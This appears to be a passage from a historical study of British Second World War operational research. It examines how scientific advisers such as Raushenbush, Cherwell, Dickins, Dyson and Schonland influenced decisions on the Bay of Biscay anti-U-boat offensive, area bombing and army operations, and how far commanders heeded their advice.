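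On 31 March Harris told the committee that losing so many aircraft would stop the bombing of Germany for four months and leave the Soviet Union to bear the whole weight of the fighting. He also said that his raids were interfering considerably with U-boat construction. Air Chief Marshal Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, objected to moving bombers because of "a theoretical calculation".

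A. V. Alexander, the minister responsible for the navy, then lowered the Admiralty's request to 175 more aircraft if the U-boats had a receiver for the new radar, and 55 if they did not. The size of the request therefore depended mostly on whether the U-boats had the receiver, which the committee did not know. The Germans had recovered one of the new radars from a bomber that came down near Rotterdam in February, but their engineers had trouble copying parts of it, and an effective receiver did not reach the U-boats until October. The Admiralty's figure of 55 was therefore the one that applied.

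Churchill decided against the transfer. Weapons and Warfare recounts that he thought even three or four sinkings a month in the Bay would be very important, but he would not take aircraft from Coastal and Bomber Commands that they needed for work he considered essential. He told the Air Ministry and the Admiralty to work out what they might ask the United States for instead. According to *The Battle of the Atlantic*, a chapter of Britain's official naval history, Portal had offered to increase the Bay patrols by some 70 aircraft through loans and redeployment. That was more than the lower of Alexander's two figures.

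Slessor had got most of what he wanted, but he was furious. The Admiralty had asked for 190 aircraft for his command without consulting him, and he had received the paper only the day before the meeting. He went straight to Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the First Sea Lord, and told him he strongly disagreed with this method, which he later described as "slide-rule strategy of the worst kind". His complaint was partly about procedure, and that part was fair. Williams had worked in Coastal Command's own section, but his calculation reached the command as another department's demand, too late for the kind of consultation that Larnder would soon require for the section's own reports.

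Slessor also objected to the use of calculation itself. In a six-page letter to Pound on 4 April, quoted in Connolly's *Marshal of the Royal Air Force Sir John Cotesworth Slessor* (2001), he professed the "deepest respect" for the scientists but said that strategy by slide rule was "not a working proposition". In his memoirs he argued that leadership, morale, courage and skill decide battles, and that no formula can contain them. He thought it dangerously misleading to suppose that anyone could forecast a battle, or decide what weapons it needed, "by doing sums". Yet he had used many calculations himself in his paper of 22 March to compare convoy protection with the Bay patrols.

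### The offensive with half the aircraft

Pound told Slessor that "enough has been written about the poor old Bay offensive" and that they should collect the aircraft and get on with it. Slessor then drafted the request to Washington, and he, Pound and the American Admiral Harold Stark signed it. It described the Bay as the trunk of the U-boat menace and said the branches would wither if the Allies struck there. The three men counted 150 aircraft already operating in the Bay and expected to find another 30 to 40. They asked for 72 more, which would bring the total to the scientists' figure of 260.

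Weapons and Warfare treats this as a complete reversal and suggests that the Air Ministry or the Admiralty had pressured Slessor. The papers Connolly cites make the change look earlier and less complete. On 30 March, the day before the committee met, Slessor had already written that the Bay was the source of the Atlantic U-boat menace, and in the letter of 4 April he called it the U-boats' "soft spot". His view had changed a great deal since 22 March, but he still did not want Harris's bombers and still rejected the scientists' method of setting the number.

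The Americans replied on 1 May that the spare aircraft the British were counting on did not exist. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the United States Navy, explained that the figures from a conference in March had been unreliable. Slessor went to Washington in June to press the case, but he never received all 72 aircraft, and no appreciable number arrived until the autumn.

Coastal Command meanwhile went ahead with the aircraft it had. It had already flown two short trials, Enclose and Enclose II, and on 13 April it began a continuous offensive with 131 aircraft, about half the number in the plans. The table uses Weapons and Warfare's figures.

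| | Enclose, 20–28 March | Enclose II, 5–13 April | Offensive, 13–30 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 115 | 86 | 131 |
| U-boats crossing | 41 | 25 | 81 |
| Hours flown | 1,300 | 980 | 2,593 |
| Sightings | 26 | 11 | 36 |
| Hours per sighting | 50 | 89 | 72 |
| Attacks | 15 | 4 | 22 |
| Attacks per U-boat crossing | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| U-boats sunk | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The planners expected 42 boats to cross during Enclose and 28 during Enclose II, close to the actual 41 and 25. Three of 41 attacks sank a boat, or about 7 per cent. Raushenbush had assumed 9 per cent, but three sinkings are too few to tell those rates apart. Aircraft attacked each boat far less often than he had forecast. If results rose in proportion to numbers, half of the planned force should have made about 0.9 attacks per crossing, but in late April it made 0.27. Raushenbush had warned that a small force would do disproportionately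 badly, and many of the aircraft lacked the new radar. Even so, aircraft with both the new radar and a Leigh Light, a searchlight for night attacks, flew nearly two-thirds of the night hours over the patrol area in April. The official RAF historians found that night sightings never became as efficient as the section had envisaged.

The German command changed tactics before anyone could settle whether more aircraft would have closed the gap. U-boat captains kept reporting that aircraft had surprised them at night without warning from their receivers. On 27 April Admiral Karl Dönitz, head of the German navy, ordered boats to stay submerged as much as possible at night and to recharge their batteries by day. If an aircraft surprised them on the surface, they were to stay there and fight it with their guns. Neither Raushenbush nor Williams had predicted this. Both had planned around an advantage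 at night, and night sightings now fell sharply.

By day, a U-boat that stayed on the surface to fight was an easier target than one that dived. According to the Air Ministry's history, 9 per cent of daylight sightings ended in a sinking early in the operation, and about 20 per cent did later. Between the start of May and the first week of August, aircraft, including some from Gibraltar and French North Africa, sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22. Weapons and Warfare gives 26 sunk and 17 damaged over 97 days. The U-boats probably shot down no more than 25 aircraft in those three months, a far better exchange for the Allies than the previous year's 16 aircraft lost for each U-boat sunk.

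On 5 August the U-boats went back to crossing submerged by day. Thirty-two boats crossed that month without loss. In September and October another 130 crossed, and aircraft sank three.

### What each side had left out

Raushenbush forecast 25 sinkings a month, or about 81 over 97 days, which is three times the real number. But the command had half the aircraft he wanted, and by the middle of June only about 60 boats a month were crossing instead of 150. Scaling the forecast in proportion to both, as the density formula does, gives about 16 sinkings, or a little over 20 if traffic in May was as heavy as in late April. By this rough estimate, the offensive did slightly better than forecast. McCue judges the scientists' predictions for the Bay "more correct than not".

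That verdict is reasonable, but the total came out well partly because two errors offset each other. Aircraft had found boats less often than the scientists expected, and the German order then made each boat much easier to sink. Dönitz could withdraw the order at any time, and after he did, no plausible number of aircraft would have produced Williams's 22 sinkings a month for the rest of a year. Slessor was therefore right that the scientists could not forecast the battle by extending the results of earlier patrols, but his explanation, that courage and morale cannot be calculated, fits what happened less well. The missing factor was the enemy's choice of tactics, which Slessor did not foresee either. Raushenbush had made a prediction about morale, suggesting that heavy losses might drive U-boat crews to mutiny. This was one of the weakest parts of his plan, since crews were still putting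 to sea in 1945.

Slessor had a stronger reason for refusing the bombers. Hunting submarines required special equipment and training, and he thought a few squadrons on loan would add little. Connolly reports that a qualified pilot needed 16 weeks of special courses to become a co-pilot in a long-range anti-submarine aircraft, and another three or four months as co-pilot to qualify as its pilot. Men from Bomber Command might have learned faster, but Raushenbush's offensive was to last only four months. Sources disagree about which aircraft sank the one submarine lost in Enclose. Weapons and Warfare credits a Whitley bomber from a training unit, which would count against Slessor's argument, but the official naval history credits a Leigh Light Wellington. The RAF's historians describe the bombing by Whitley crews, most of them from training units, as generally erratic.

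He also knew of aircraft that the Admiralty's request had not taken into account. In February 1943 the Allies had about 820 maritime aircraft covering the western side of the Atlantic and 300 on the convoy routes on the eastern side, although by spring few U-boats were operating off the American coast. Moving some of the western aircraft east would have been a much smaller loss to the Allies than taking bombers from Harris. But King controlled many of these aircraft, and the British could not make him send them.

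The case for putting convoys first looks strong in hindsight. U-boats sank 108 ships in March, and in the next two months warships and aircraft around the convoys broke the attack. Germany lost 41 U-boats in May, and Dönitz withdrew the survivors from the North Atlantic routes before the Bay offensive produced most of its results. Between January and May, U-boats sank only two ships in Atlantic convoys while an anti-submarine aircraft was present. The naval history concludes that if Britain had lost the Atlantic battle that spring, the main cause would have been the lack of two more squadrons of very-long-range aircraft to escort convoys. Moving such aircraft to the Bay would have been a serious mistake, but the Admiralty was asking for Harris's bombers, not these.

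Harris's claims about his own bombers were weaker than the scientists' figures. According to *The Battle of the Atlantic*, raids on U-boat yards and on the Biscay bases had no appreciable effect on the Atlantic battle in this period. Between January and May the British and Americans lost 266 bombers on those raids, more than the 190 that the Admiralty wanted for the Bay. The Admiralty was partly to blame, since in March it was still asking for heavier attacks on the bases. Blackett's analysis, as McCue describes it, showed that bombing the U-boat shelters there was almost useless. Officers on both sides of the dispute evidently found calculations more persuasive when the results supported a request already made.

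Churchill's decision is therefore easier to defend than some of the arguments he heard for it. He had to compare sinkings in the Bay with convoy protection and the bombing of Germany, and the scientists had estimated only what more aircraft would do in the Bay. A veto would not have won them the bombers, because they wanted the committee to provide aircraft for an operation, not to stop one. But their work helped to keep the patrols going when powerful opponents considered them a waste, and the patrols proved worthwhile. McCue reached the same conclusion about the search effort in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (1990), and rated maximum submergence the most effective of the German innovations. Even that defence left a boat less time to hunt ships, because it had to cross the Bay slowly under water, and a count of sinkings does not include this effect.

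Near the end of May, Slessor told the Anti-U-boat Committee that events in the Bay had vindicated the calculations in Raushenbush's plan. He went further in a foreword to the history of Coastal Command's section by C. H. Waddington, a biologist who had served in it. He praised "strategy by slide-rule" and gave Blackett, Williams, Larnder and their colleagues a great deal of the credit for victory in the Bay. The attack on doing sums is in his memoirs, *The Central Blue*, which Law dates to 1956.

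Weapons and Warfare dates the foreword to 1946 and supposes that Slessor had forgotten it by the time he wrote his memoirs. But Law, in *Derek Law's Bibliography*, records that Waddington's book was written at the end of the war and not published until 1973 for security reasons, so Slessor may have written the foreword after the memoirs. The foreword and the memoirs also conflict less than they seem to, because in the memoirs Slessor said that nobody could fight a modern war without statistics. He accepted the scientists' measurements of how his crews searched and attacked, but objected when another department used their forecast to decide how many aircraft his command needed.

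## Bomber Command: advice that was unwelcome

Harris, who kept his bombers in March 1943, had his own operational research section, created as a result of an inquiry whose findings many senior officers rejected outright. In the summer of 1941 Lord Cherwell had David Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet's secretariat, compare crews' reports of night raids with 650 photographs their aircraft had taken while bombing. Only a third of the aircraft credited with attacking their target had come within five miles of it, as Wakelam (2011) recounts in *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*. In thick haze the figure was one in fifteen, according to Gordon's review of *The Science of Bombing*, Wakelam's book on the section. Portal took the findings seriously and on 11 September recommended to Churchill that Bomber Command should have a research section. It began work a week later under B. G. Dickins,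 who had taken part in the Biggin Hill trials before the war.

Butt had no power over Bomber Command, but he did not depend on it either, and Cherwell could show Churchill the results. In March 1942 Cherwell used the same access to promote a much less reliable calculation of his own.

### Cherwell's estimate

In February 1942, the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of the German population, especially industrial workers. Ministers were still debating whether to keep expanding the bomber force or give more of the country's resources to the Army and Navy. According to Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum*, Cherwell sent Churchill a short minute during this debate, dated 30 March, that became known as the dehousing paper.

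Cherwell started from German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns. On average, a ton of bombs on a built-up area had made between 100 and 200 people homeless. A British bomber flew about 14 sorties in its lifetime, and the new ones would carry about three tons, so each would drop roughly 40 tons in all. The factories expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of the bombs landed on the built-up areas of Germany's 58 largest towns, the total would be

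10,000 × 40 × ½ = 200,000 tons

and, at 100 to 200 people a ton, between 20 and 40 million people would lose their homes. About 22 million people lived in those towns. Cherwell concluded that bombing could make the great majority of them homeless, and he had little doubt that this would break the spirit of the German people.

Tizard calculated that the estimate was five times too high, and Blackett six times, according to a summary quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard*, which adds that a survey after the war put the error at ten times. The table applies these corrections and also allows for bombs that fall on houses already in ruins, which Cherwell's calculation left out. If the bombs fall at random, the share of people who lose their homes is 1 − e^(−*r*), where *r* is the number of homeless calculated without this allowance, divided by 22 million.

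| | Homeless in the simple sum | Share of the 22 million, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cherwell's estimate | 20–40 million | 60–84% |
| One-fifth of it (Tizard) | 4–8 million | 17–30% |
| One-sixth of it (Blackett) | 3.3–6.7 million | 14–26% |
| One-tenth of it (the post-war claim) | 2–4 million | 9–17% |

Blackett later said the main mistake was to assume that every bomber due from the factories by a given date would have dropped all its bombs by then. A bomber delivered in May 1943 could hardly have flown 14 sorties by June. Expecting half of the bombs to hit built-up areas was also optimistic, given what Butt had found at Cherwell's own request, although Cherwell was counting on new radar equipment to improve accuracy.

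### What Tizard disputed

Copies of the correspondence survive among the papers of Solly Zuckerman, a scientist who studied the effects of bombing. The quarrel looks narrower in the archive's summaries than in later accounts. Cherwell's figures agreed with what the air staff already believed. In a minute to Norman Bottomley on 2 April 1942, J. W. Baker compared Cherwell's estimate of the tonnage needed for decisive damage with one by Arthur Tedder, a senior RAF commander. Baker found only slight differences and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. In a minute to Churchill on 6 April, the Air Secretary, Sir Archibald Sinclair, called the calculations "simple, clear and convincing", but added that bomber production would reach the necessary scale only under certain conditions.

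Tizard did not reply until two weeks later. In a minute to Cherwell on 20 April 1942, he said that the policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943. He came closer to agreement in a letter to Sinclair the same day, writing that he did not disagree with the bombing policy but thought it could succeed only on a much larger scale. Cherwell answered Tizard by letter on 22 April that even Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany.

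Cherwell's answer had some basis. His minute had reported signs of strain in Hull after the loss of only a tenth of its houses, and even a fifth of the destruction he estimated would have left every large German town worse damaged than Hull. The policy could therefore still be defended despite a fivefold error, as long as ministers accepted that homeless people would stop supporting the war or working for it.

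This was the weakest step in the argument, and the British evidence gave it little support. In a letter to *The Times* of 27 April 1961, J. D. Bernal, a physicist who had worked on bomb damage for the Ministry of Home Security, described a careful survey of casualties and morale in Birmingham. He recalled that Cherwell accepted that the raids had not much affected the city's morale or production, and from this inferred that German cities needed much heavier bombing. Heavier bombing might have had a different effect, but a survey of people who had kept working could not show that.

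C. P. Snow, a novelist and former government scientist, made the dispute famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), he said that the minority view had been "not only defeated, but squashed", and that the strategic bombing survey had found Cherwell's estimates ten times too high. Zuckerman traced the claim about the estimates to a lecture by Blackett. On 20 May 1961 he wrote to the Earl of Birkenhead that the American survey's report on housing did not mention an overestimate by Cherwell. Birkenhead replied on 6 June, agreeing that Snow must have relied on Blackett. He also passed on the physicist R. V. Jones's opinion that Blackett had moral reasons for trying to prove the bombing policy wrong.

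Blackett may have had moral reasons for his advice, and he worked for the Admiralty, which was competing with Bomber Command for aircraft. Neither affects his point about delivery dates. But his lecture is not a good enough source for the figure of ten. Snow's account also fits Blackett better than Tizard, who had told the Air Secretary that he did not oppose the policy.

Cherwell had no executive authority, but his position gave him more influence than most people who did. He sent his statistical staff's findings to Churchill as personal minutes, often with a recommendation or a draft for Churchill to sign, according to a catalogue by the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024). His opinion could become an instruction from the Prime Minister. Tizard and Blackett could check the arithmetic, but they had no comparable way to get their corrections to Churchill. By the time Tizard wrote, Sinclair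 had already endorsed the estimate.

A scientific veto over bombing policy would probably have made things worse, since Churchill would almost certainly have given it to Cherwell. Sending the calculation to a scientist outside Cherwell's staff before it went to ministers would have been more useful. Cherwell could criticise such calculations sharply, as he did a year later when Raushenbush's figures supported diverting bombers from German cities.

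### What Harris heard

Dickins's section had a narrower job. Harris's predecessor, who had asked for the section, wanted to know how to get more bombs on the target for each aircraft lost. Its scientists did not study which kinds of target were best to bomb, and a department of the Ministry of Home Security assessed the damage to the German economy. So a scientist at Bomber Command could spend months working out how to get more bombs to Berlin without anyone asking him whether bombing Berlin would shorten the war.

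The section had a great deal of influence on the questions within its remit. According to the Air Ministry's history, Harris "drew heavily" on his scientists' advice, and Dickins could see him at any time. The section recommended sending at least 50 bombers an hour over a target, or 80 when the moon was high, to reduce losses to night fighters. Headquarters thought this a large number and gave the order with some trepidation. Before the thousand-bomber raid on Cologne in May 1942, Harris asked how many aircraft would collide. The section estimated no more than one collision an hour, and a later study found that the raid had lost one aircraft to collision. In May 1943, after another inquiry by the section, Harris told his groups that weaving to avoid anti-aircraft fire over a heavily defended target was pointless.

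Crews disliked some of this advice because they feared collisions more than the fighters they rarely saw. Harris had less reason to dislike it, since it supported the concentrated, accurate raids he wanted. His response to it is therefore weak evidence of how he treated advice that went against him.

Freeman Dyson, later a well-known physicist, joined the section in July 1943 at the age of 19. His *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006) contrasts Dickins with Blackett. Blackett had a secure academic job and could threaten to resign, and admirals respected him as a former naval officer. Dickins was a career civil servant with no such standing. In Dyson's account, Dickins gave Harris "information rather than advice" and never raised serious questions about his tactics or strategy. In a 1998 Web of Stories interview, *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, Dyson called Dickins spineless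 and said that he never told Harris anything Harris did not want to hear.

The most specific story comes from extracts of Dyson's memoir, published as *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command* (1979). A sergeant brought Dickins a map of a raid on Frankfurt, with the bombs plotted around a circle three miles in radius. Few had landed inside it. Dickins told her to redraw the circle with a five-mile radius before the map went to Harris. The new circle enclosed 2.8 times the area, so it would have contained more bombs. Harris could still have read the result correctly if he had checked the scale, but Dickins evidently hoped for a better first impression.

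Dyson and his immediate superior, Reuben Smeed, also wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber. They believed that the gunners were of little use at night, and that a lighter bomber with five men aboard instead of seven would fly 50 miles an hour faster. A fall in losses from 4 to 3 per cent per raid would have raised a crew's chance of completing a tour of 30 raids from 29 per cent (0.96 to the power of 30) to 40 per cent. Even if the change had saved no aircraft, two fewer men would have been aboard each one shot down.

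Dyson says Dickins never had the courage to press this on Harris, who "might even have listened". The section did recommend carrying less ammunition for the rear turrets, which saved weight without raising the question of whether bombers needed the gunners.

### Dyson's memory and the section's papers

Wakelam, a former air force officer who worked through the command's files, found a headquarters much more open to advice. He quotes Dickins's statement that frank advice was "always welcomed", even when nobody had asked for it. Gordon objects that Wakelam's book relies too heavily on Dickins's own history of the section, which supplies 21 of the first 30 footnotes in one chapter. The Air Ministry's history has a similar weakness, because it also relies on the sections' own accounts.

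The minutes that Wakelam quotes are better evidence. In February 1944 Dickins sent Harris's deputy a study arguing for a change of tactics. The section had long worried that raids were too predictable, and wanted to split the long stream of bombers into smaller forces with more diversions. Harris wrote back on 25 February, "I agree." On 22 March the headquarters sent its groups a letter describing the new tactics. Dickins had questioned Harris's tactics in writing, although Dyson says Dickins never did.

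But Harris did not follow the advice consistently. On 30 March he sent 795 bombers to Nuremberg without diversionary raids, along a route with a straight leg of about 250 miles that passed close to two of the beacons where German fighters gathered. Ninety-five failed to return, compared with about 40 at the usual loss rate of about 5 per cent. According to the Air Ministry's history, headquarters had not wanted to give up the old tactics until it was sure they were outdated, and Harris ordered the change only after several bad losses.

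Dyson's main complaint was about strategy. By January 1944 he was convinced that the raids on Berlin had failed, because the bombs were scattering more widely while losses rose. Harris continued them until 24 March. Bomber Command lost 492 bombers in the 16 raids, and Dyson says in the second part of his essay that production in Berlin went on increasing. Wakelam's examples of good advice are about navigation, marking targets and avoiding fighters. Dickins could have been frank with Harris about all of these and still avoided telling him that the campaign was not working.

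Files are also a poor guide to self-censorship, since an adviser who decides not to raise a subject usually leaves no minute about it. Dyson could see some of what Dickins kept back, but he was a very junior member of the section and did not attend Dickins's conversations with Harris. He was also recalling events after 35 years or more, and his accounts do not always agree. The section's worst failure was its failure to discover that German fighters had upward-firing guns, which let a pilot attack a bomber from underneath without the crew seeing him. In the memoir, Dyson says that the section had a theory of upward-firing guns and that it proved correct. In the 2006 essay, he says that the section did not know such guns existed and learned of them too late. If the second version is right, the section had no knowledge of the guns to withhold from Harris.

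### The Lancaster's escape hatch

Mike O'Loughlin, who shared Dyson's office, studied what happened to men whose bombers went down. Crews had to leave through a hatch in the floor, wearing a parachute harness and bulky clothing, usually in the dark and in an aircraft out of control. The Halifax's hatch was 24 inches wide and the Lancaster's was 22. The Air Ministry and Dyson give different survival figures, but the Lancaster's is the lowest in both sets.

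| | Air Ministry: missing aircrew who became prisoners | Dyson, 1979: crews of lost aircraft who escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster | 11% | 15% |
| Stirling | 17% | 25% |
| Halifax | 29% | 25% |
| American day bombers | no figure | 50% |

A Lancaster carried seven men. On the Air Ministry's figures, about 77 men survived as prisoners for every 100 Lancasters lost. At the Halifax's rate, about 203 would have survived. The hatch may not account for the whole difference. The section thought that the Lancaster's narrow body made it harder to reach the exit, and that the aircraft might be more likely to break up in the air. It suggested a new hatch in the rear floor, a review of all hatches to prevent jamming, and more emergency drill. This was a different kind of failure from Dickins's silence over the turrets, because the section reported the problem and proposed a remedy.

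Dyson gave conflicting accounts of whether O'Loughlin got the hatch enlarged in time. In the memoir, O'Loughlin struggled alone for two years and "ultimately he succeeded". In *Freeman Dyson on the Bombing of Civilians* (1979), which reprints other passages from the book, Dyson adds that O'Loughlin saved many lives. But in the Web of Stories interview, Dyson called it a hopeless battle that O'Loughlin never won before the war ended. If the interview is right, the larger hatch came too late to save the crews he was worried about. O'Loughlin had arrived at the same time as Dyson, in July 1943, so a full two years would have taken him past the German surrender in May 1945.

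Dyson blamed commanders who did not take the problem seriously. He may be right, but changes to aircraft were slow even when Bomber Command demanded them. The section believed that a single shot could explode a partly empty fuel tank, and the Royal Aircraft Establishment confirmed this by firing one incendiary round into each of two such tanks. One remedy was to fill the space above the petrol with nitrogen. In April 1943 the command asked for this on all its four-engined bombers as soon as possible, and the work had the highest priority. The first aircraft with the system flew on operations a year later, with defects, and few others had it by the end of the war. A hatch was a simpler job, but O'Loughlin was pursuing it without such backing.

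### The rule, or one man's favour?

Coastal Command's scientists worked under the same rule, yet they told their officers that crews were aiming badly and that one squadron's radar was far worse than the rest. So the lack of executive authority cannot by itself explain Dickins's caution. Dyson attributes the difference to Blackett's reputation and the fact that he had another job to go to. That is plausible for Blackett, but Larnder was not a celebrated professor either. He compared his section's freedom to a court jester's. His superiors at Coastal Command let him write bluntly, and he could be fairly confident that they would continue to.

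The Ministry of Aircraft Production employed Dickins's section, but Dickins could do little without Harris's goodwill. Dyson says that the command disliked civilians wandering around its squadrons and that most of the scientists had to stay in their offices, though the Air Ministry's history describes some who were attached to groups as observers. Sebastian Pease, a young colleague of Dyson's, spent most of his time with the squadrons because he was the expert on a navigation system that their crews used. A scientist who helped crews use their equipment could expect easier access than one who wanted to know whether the raids were worth flying.

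The advisory rule made this dependence worse, because if Harris stopped listening, Dickins had no recognised way to appeal to Harris's superiors. Butt had been in a much better position in 1941. His news was worse than any Dickins seems to have brought, and although many officers refused to believe it, they could not keep it from Churchill.

A veto would probably not have helped Dickins. He was willing to redraw a circle to avoid displeasing Harris, so he was unlikely to forbid him to bomb Berlin. The scientists also needed somebody to order changes to the turrets and the hatch, which a veto could not do. A specialist who could refuse to accept the Lancaster before it entered service might have obtained a wider hatch, but by 1943 the same refusal would have meant grounding much of the bomber force. The case for requiring the section's sign-off on routes is stronger. Before Nuremberg, if Dickins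 had been willing to refuse, Harris would have had to overrule the section openly and knowingly depart from tactics he had approved a month earlier. A secure post and the right to send his findings to the Air Ministry would have done more to make Dickins willing to refuse than the power to do so.

### The adviser who stays

Dyson blamed himself as well as Dickins. His analysis had shown that by 1944 experienced crews were being shot down as often as new ones, which contradicted both what the command told its crews and the findings of an earlier study by the section. He blamed himself in particular for not taking this result seriously enough, since it pointed to an attack that even an experienced crew could not see coming. Interpreting his own figures was his job, and he needed nobody's permission to do it.

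His account of the bombing itself is more troubling. At the start of the war he called himself a follower of Gandhi and opposed all violence. He came to accept bombing, and then the indiscriminate bombing of cities, because he believed it was helping to win the war. When he stopped believing that, he told himself that he was at least saving the lives of bomber crews. By the last spring of the war, he wrote, he had "no moral position at all". He thought the organisation of Bomber Command made this easy, because neither the man aiming the bombs nor the scientist calculating probabilities felt personally responsible for the dead. He had a low opinion of Harris, but gave him credit for being willing to take responsibility.

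The advisory rule can encourage the same feeling, because an adviser may conclude that he has no responsibility if the commander answers for the result. But the rule makes the commander responsible for the order he gives, and he cannot answer for something his adviser knew and did not tell him. The adviser is responsible for that. On Dyson's evidence, Dickins bears more of this responsibility than Dyson does, because Dickins could walk into Harris's office and Dyson could not. Dyson also could not have ended the raids by leaving, because somebody else would have done his calculations.

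That is a good reply to the charge that he could have stopped the bombing, but it does little to explain why he went on helping with it. Saving crews was a worthy aim, but it could not be separated from the bombing, because every bomber that came home could go out again. The section's own measure of success, bombs on target per aircraft lost, combined the two. O'Loughlin had a stronger reason to stay, since a wider hatch would have saved men whose aircraft was already lost and could not bomb again. Dyson wrote that his friend had saved many lives and he himself had saved none, and that in the last months of the war he could no longer find any excuses.

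## Two advisers in the 1944 campaign: Schonland and Zuckerman

Dickins depended on Harris's goodwill, but nobody had set out how an adviser should earn it or how far it would protect him. Basil Schonland, a South African physicist, tried to provide that guidance for the army. He was scientific adviser at 21 Army Group, General Bernard Montgomery's headquarters for the invasion of north-west Europe, from the spring of 1944 until that November. In February 1951 he wrote 14 points of advice for anyone who might hold the post again. A Canadian journal published them as *Working with Montgomery* (Schonland, 2006).

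Late in 1943 Charles Ellis, the War Office's scientific adviser, asked Montgomery whether he would like a small team of scientists to observe his battles. Montgomery reportedly replied, "I observe my own battles." Copp (1994) writes in *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* that Montgomery nevertheless accepted an adviser and an operational research section on his own staff, but would not let outsiders in England see operational information.

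### Schonland's rules

An army group in the field had three headquarters: a small tactical one for the commander, a main one for the chief of staff and the planners, and a rear one for matters such as pay and transport. Schonland insisted that the adviser belonged at the main headquarters, because anywhere else he would know almost nothing of operations and be "quite valueless". He had been left in London with the rear headquarters, and had to appeal to the chief of staff, Major-General Francis de Guingand, to get himself moved.

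Schonland also kept his staff small. Other brigadiers expected him to ask for several officers and clerks, but he took only a major, a clerk and a driver. In the first weeks of a campaign, every extra adviser took up space that could have gone to a fighting man or a load of shells. A small staff also showed that he was not "building an empire". When de Guingand later cut down the main headquarters, he told Schonland not to worry, because Schonland was useful and had very few staff.

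As adviser, Schonland lacked executive authority even over the scientists in the research section, No. 2 ORS. The section answered to the brigadier for staff duties, who dealt with training and equipment policy. Since it studied many of the same things, Schonland thought having it report to him would have caused confusion and friction. The brigadier was also in touch with the forward units almost every day and could persuade them to receive the scientists kindly. Schonland advised him on what the section should study, whether it was doing its job properly and who should work in it, and took direct charge only of its work on air support.

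Schonland was a brigadier himself, and thought that a lower rank would have made the work almost impossible. He believed that the adviser also had to eat with the other brigadiers until they stopped greeting him with "polite reserve" and used his first name. He saw Montgomery extremely rarely. The staff took its advice to de Guingand, the chief of staff, who accepted full responsibility for the action that followed, so Schonland considered himself de Guingand's adviser.

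Schonland saw his main task as getting the section's recommendations acted on. Copp describes how he did this after Bomber Command's raid on Caen on 7 July 1944. Two of the scientists, Michael Swann and H. A. Sargeaunt, decided on their own to study how much the bombing had helped the next day's attack, and concluded it had helped very little. Schonland took their report to de Guingand, and the section then received orders to study every later heavy-bomber attack in support of the army. A few weeks earlier, nobody at the headquarters where the scientists were staying had been interested in their work.

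Schonland's influence was weaker outside the army. The RAF claimed that its rocket-firing Typhoons had destroyed 89 German tanks at Mortain in August. The section searched the ground and found 43 tanks, only seven of which showed signs of a rocket hit. The tactical air force accepted the facts but insisted that nobody should base recommendations about weapons or tactics on them. Schonland remarked that there must have been fairies in Normandy who could carry off tanks. He then negotiated an agreement for joint investigations. One of these found that pilots would have to fire 350 rockets at a small gun position for an even chance of hitting it, which gives each rocket about a one in 500 chance.

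### The price of the place

Working inside Montgomery's headquarters limited what Schonland could report to London. The War Office had its own scientific adviser, who wanted to know what the scientists in France were finding. Schonland could send him purely technical information, but Montgomery or de Guingand had to approve anything about the commander's operations, which could take a long time simply because both men were busy. Schonland wrote that the scientists were there to serve the commander "and no one else", and that if a report went back without approval, "the ORS and the SA would go back too", meaning the operational research section and himself as scientific adviser.

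Larnder's rules at Coastal Command had also required approval before a report left the command, but Schonland stated the penalty. He thought a commander needed absolute loyalty from his staff, and Montgomery would understandably have shut out anyone who sent comments on his battles to his superiors. But some of the section's findings mattered most to people elsewhere. After D-Day, John Fairlie, a Canadian artillery officer in the section, reported that self-propelled guns firing during the run-in to one group of beaches had done no serious damage to the defences. This was more useful to the planners of other landings than to Montgomery, who was not going to repeat the Normandy landings.

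Schonland describes no occasion when he wanted to warn London but kept quiet. He got on very well with de Guingand, whom he found kind and accessible, so his experience did not test the rule severely. An adviser who believed that his commander was making a serious mistake would have had to persuade the chief of staff, say nothing more, or lose his post and probably the section's place.

At the end of the section's own history of its work, the scientists complained that many of their ideas had never been tried because they were "only ideas buried in reports that were never read". They concluded that a research section could be low in rank but needed a senior adviser to make sure its ideas were tried. Schonland could have done this, but he had left just as they were learning to produce really valuable information.

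Schonland thought this too gloomy. He replied that commanders had adopted many of the ideas, and that some of the reports had readers "at very high levels indeed". It took a long time to persuade busy commanders to change their tactics, and the campaign had ended only a few months after the section began working effectively. Swann also felt that the army had undervalued the work, but Copp sides with Schonland, whom he considers better placed to judge.

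That is probably true of the months before November 1944, when Schonland was at headquarters. It is less convincing for the winter and spring, when the scientists stayed on without him. The head of the section, Patrick Johnson, in effect took over as adviser while remaining under the brigadier for staff duties. Schonland admitted that, judging by the complaint, this arrangement had not been entirely successful. He and the section agreed on this point, since his own rules required a brigadier who could press for action. At First Canadian Army, the senior gunner's interest made up for the lack of such a brigadier. When the section found gross inaccuracies in a Canadian artillery bombardment, he was eager to use its work, and the scientists worked closely with his headquarters until the end of the war.

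Schonland also recorded a bad idea of his own. Before D-Day he worked out how to clear a path through a minefield by dropping a string of small bombs from a low-flying aircraft, and he had a high-level conference called to consider it. The commander of the tactical air force pointed out, "with some heat", that clearing each minefield would almost certainly kill several airmen. The scheme might have cleared the mines, but Schonland had not properly considered the danger to the airmen, and he conceded that the commander was right.

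### Zuckerman's railway plan

The same problem arose on a far larger scale over the French railways. Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist known before the war for his work on monkeys and apes, became scientific adviser to Air Chief Marshal Sir Arthur Tedder in the Mediterranean in 1943. There he examined captured ground to find out what Allied bombing had done. In The New York Review of Books in 1990, he recalled that attacks on six railway centres between Naples and Palermo had virtually paralysed the rail network before the Allies landed in Sicily. In his report of December 1943, he recommended attacking large centres, where repair shops, locomotives and wagons stood close together and fires could spread among them.

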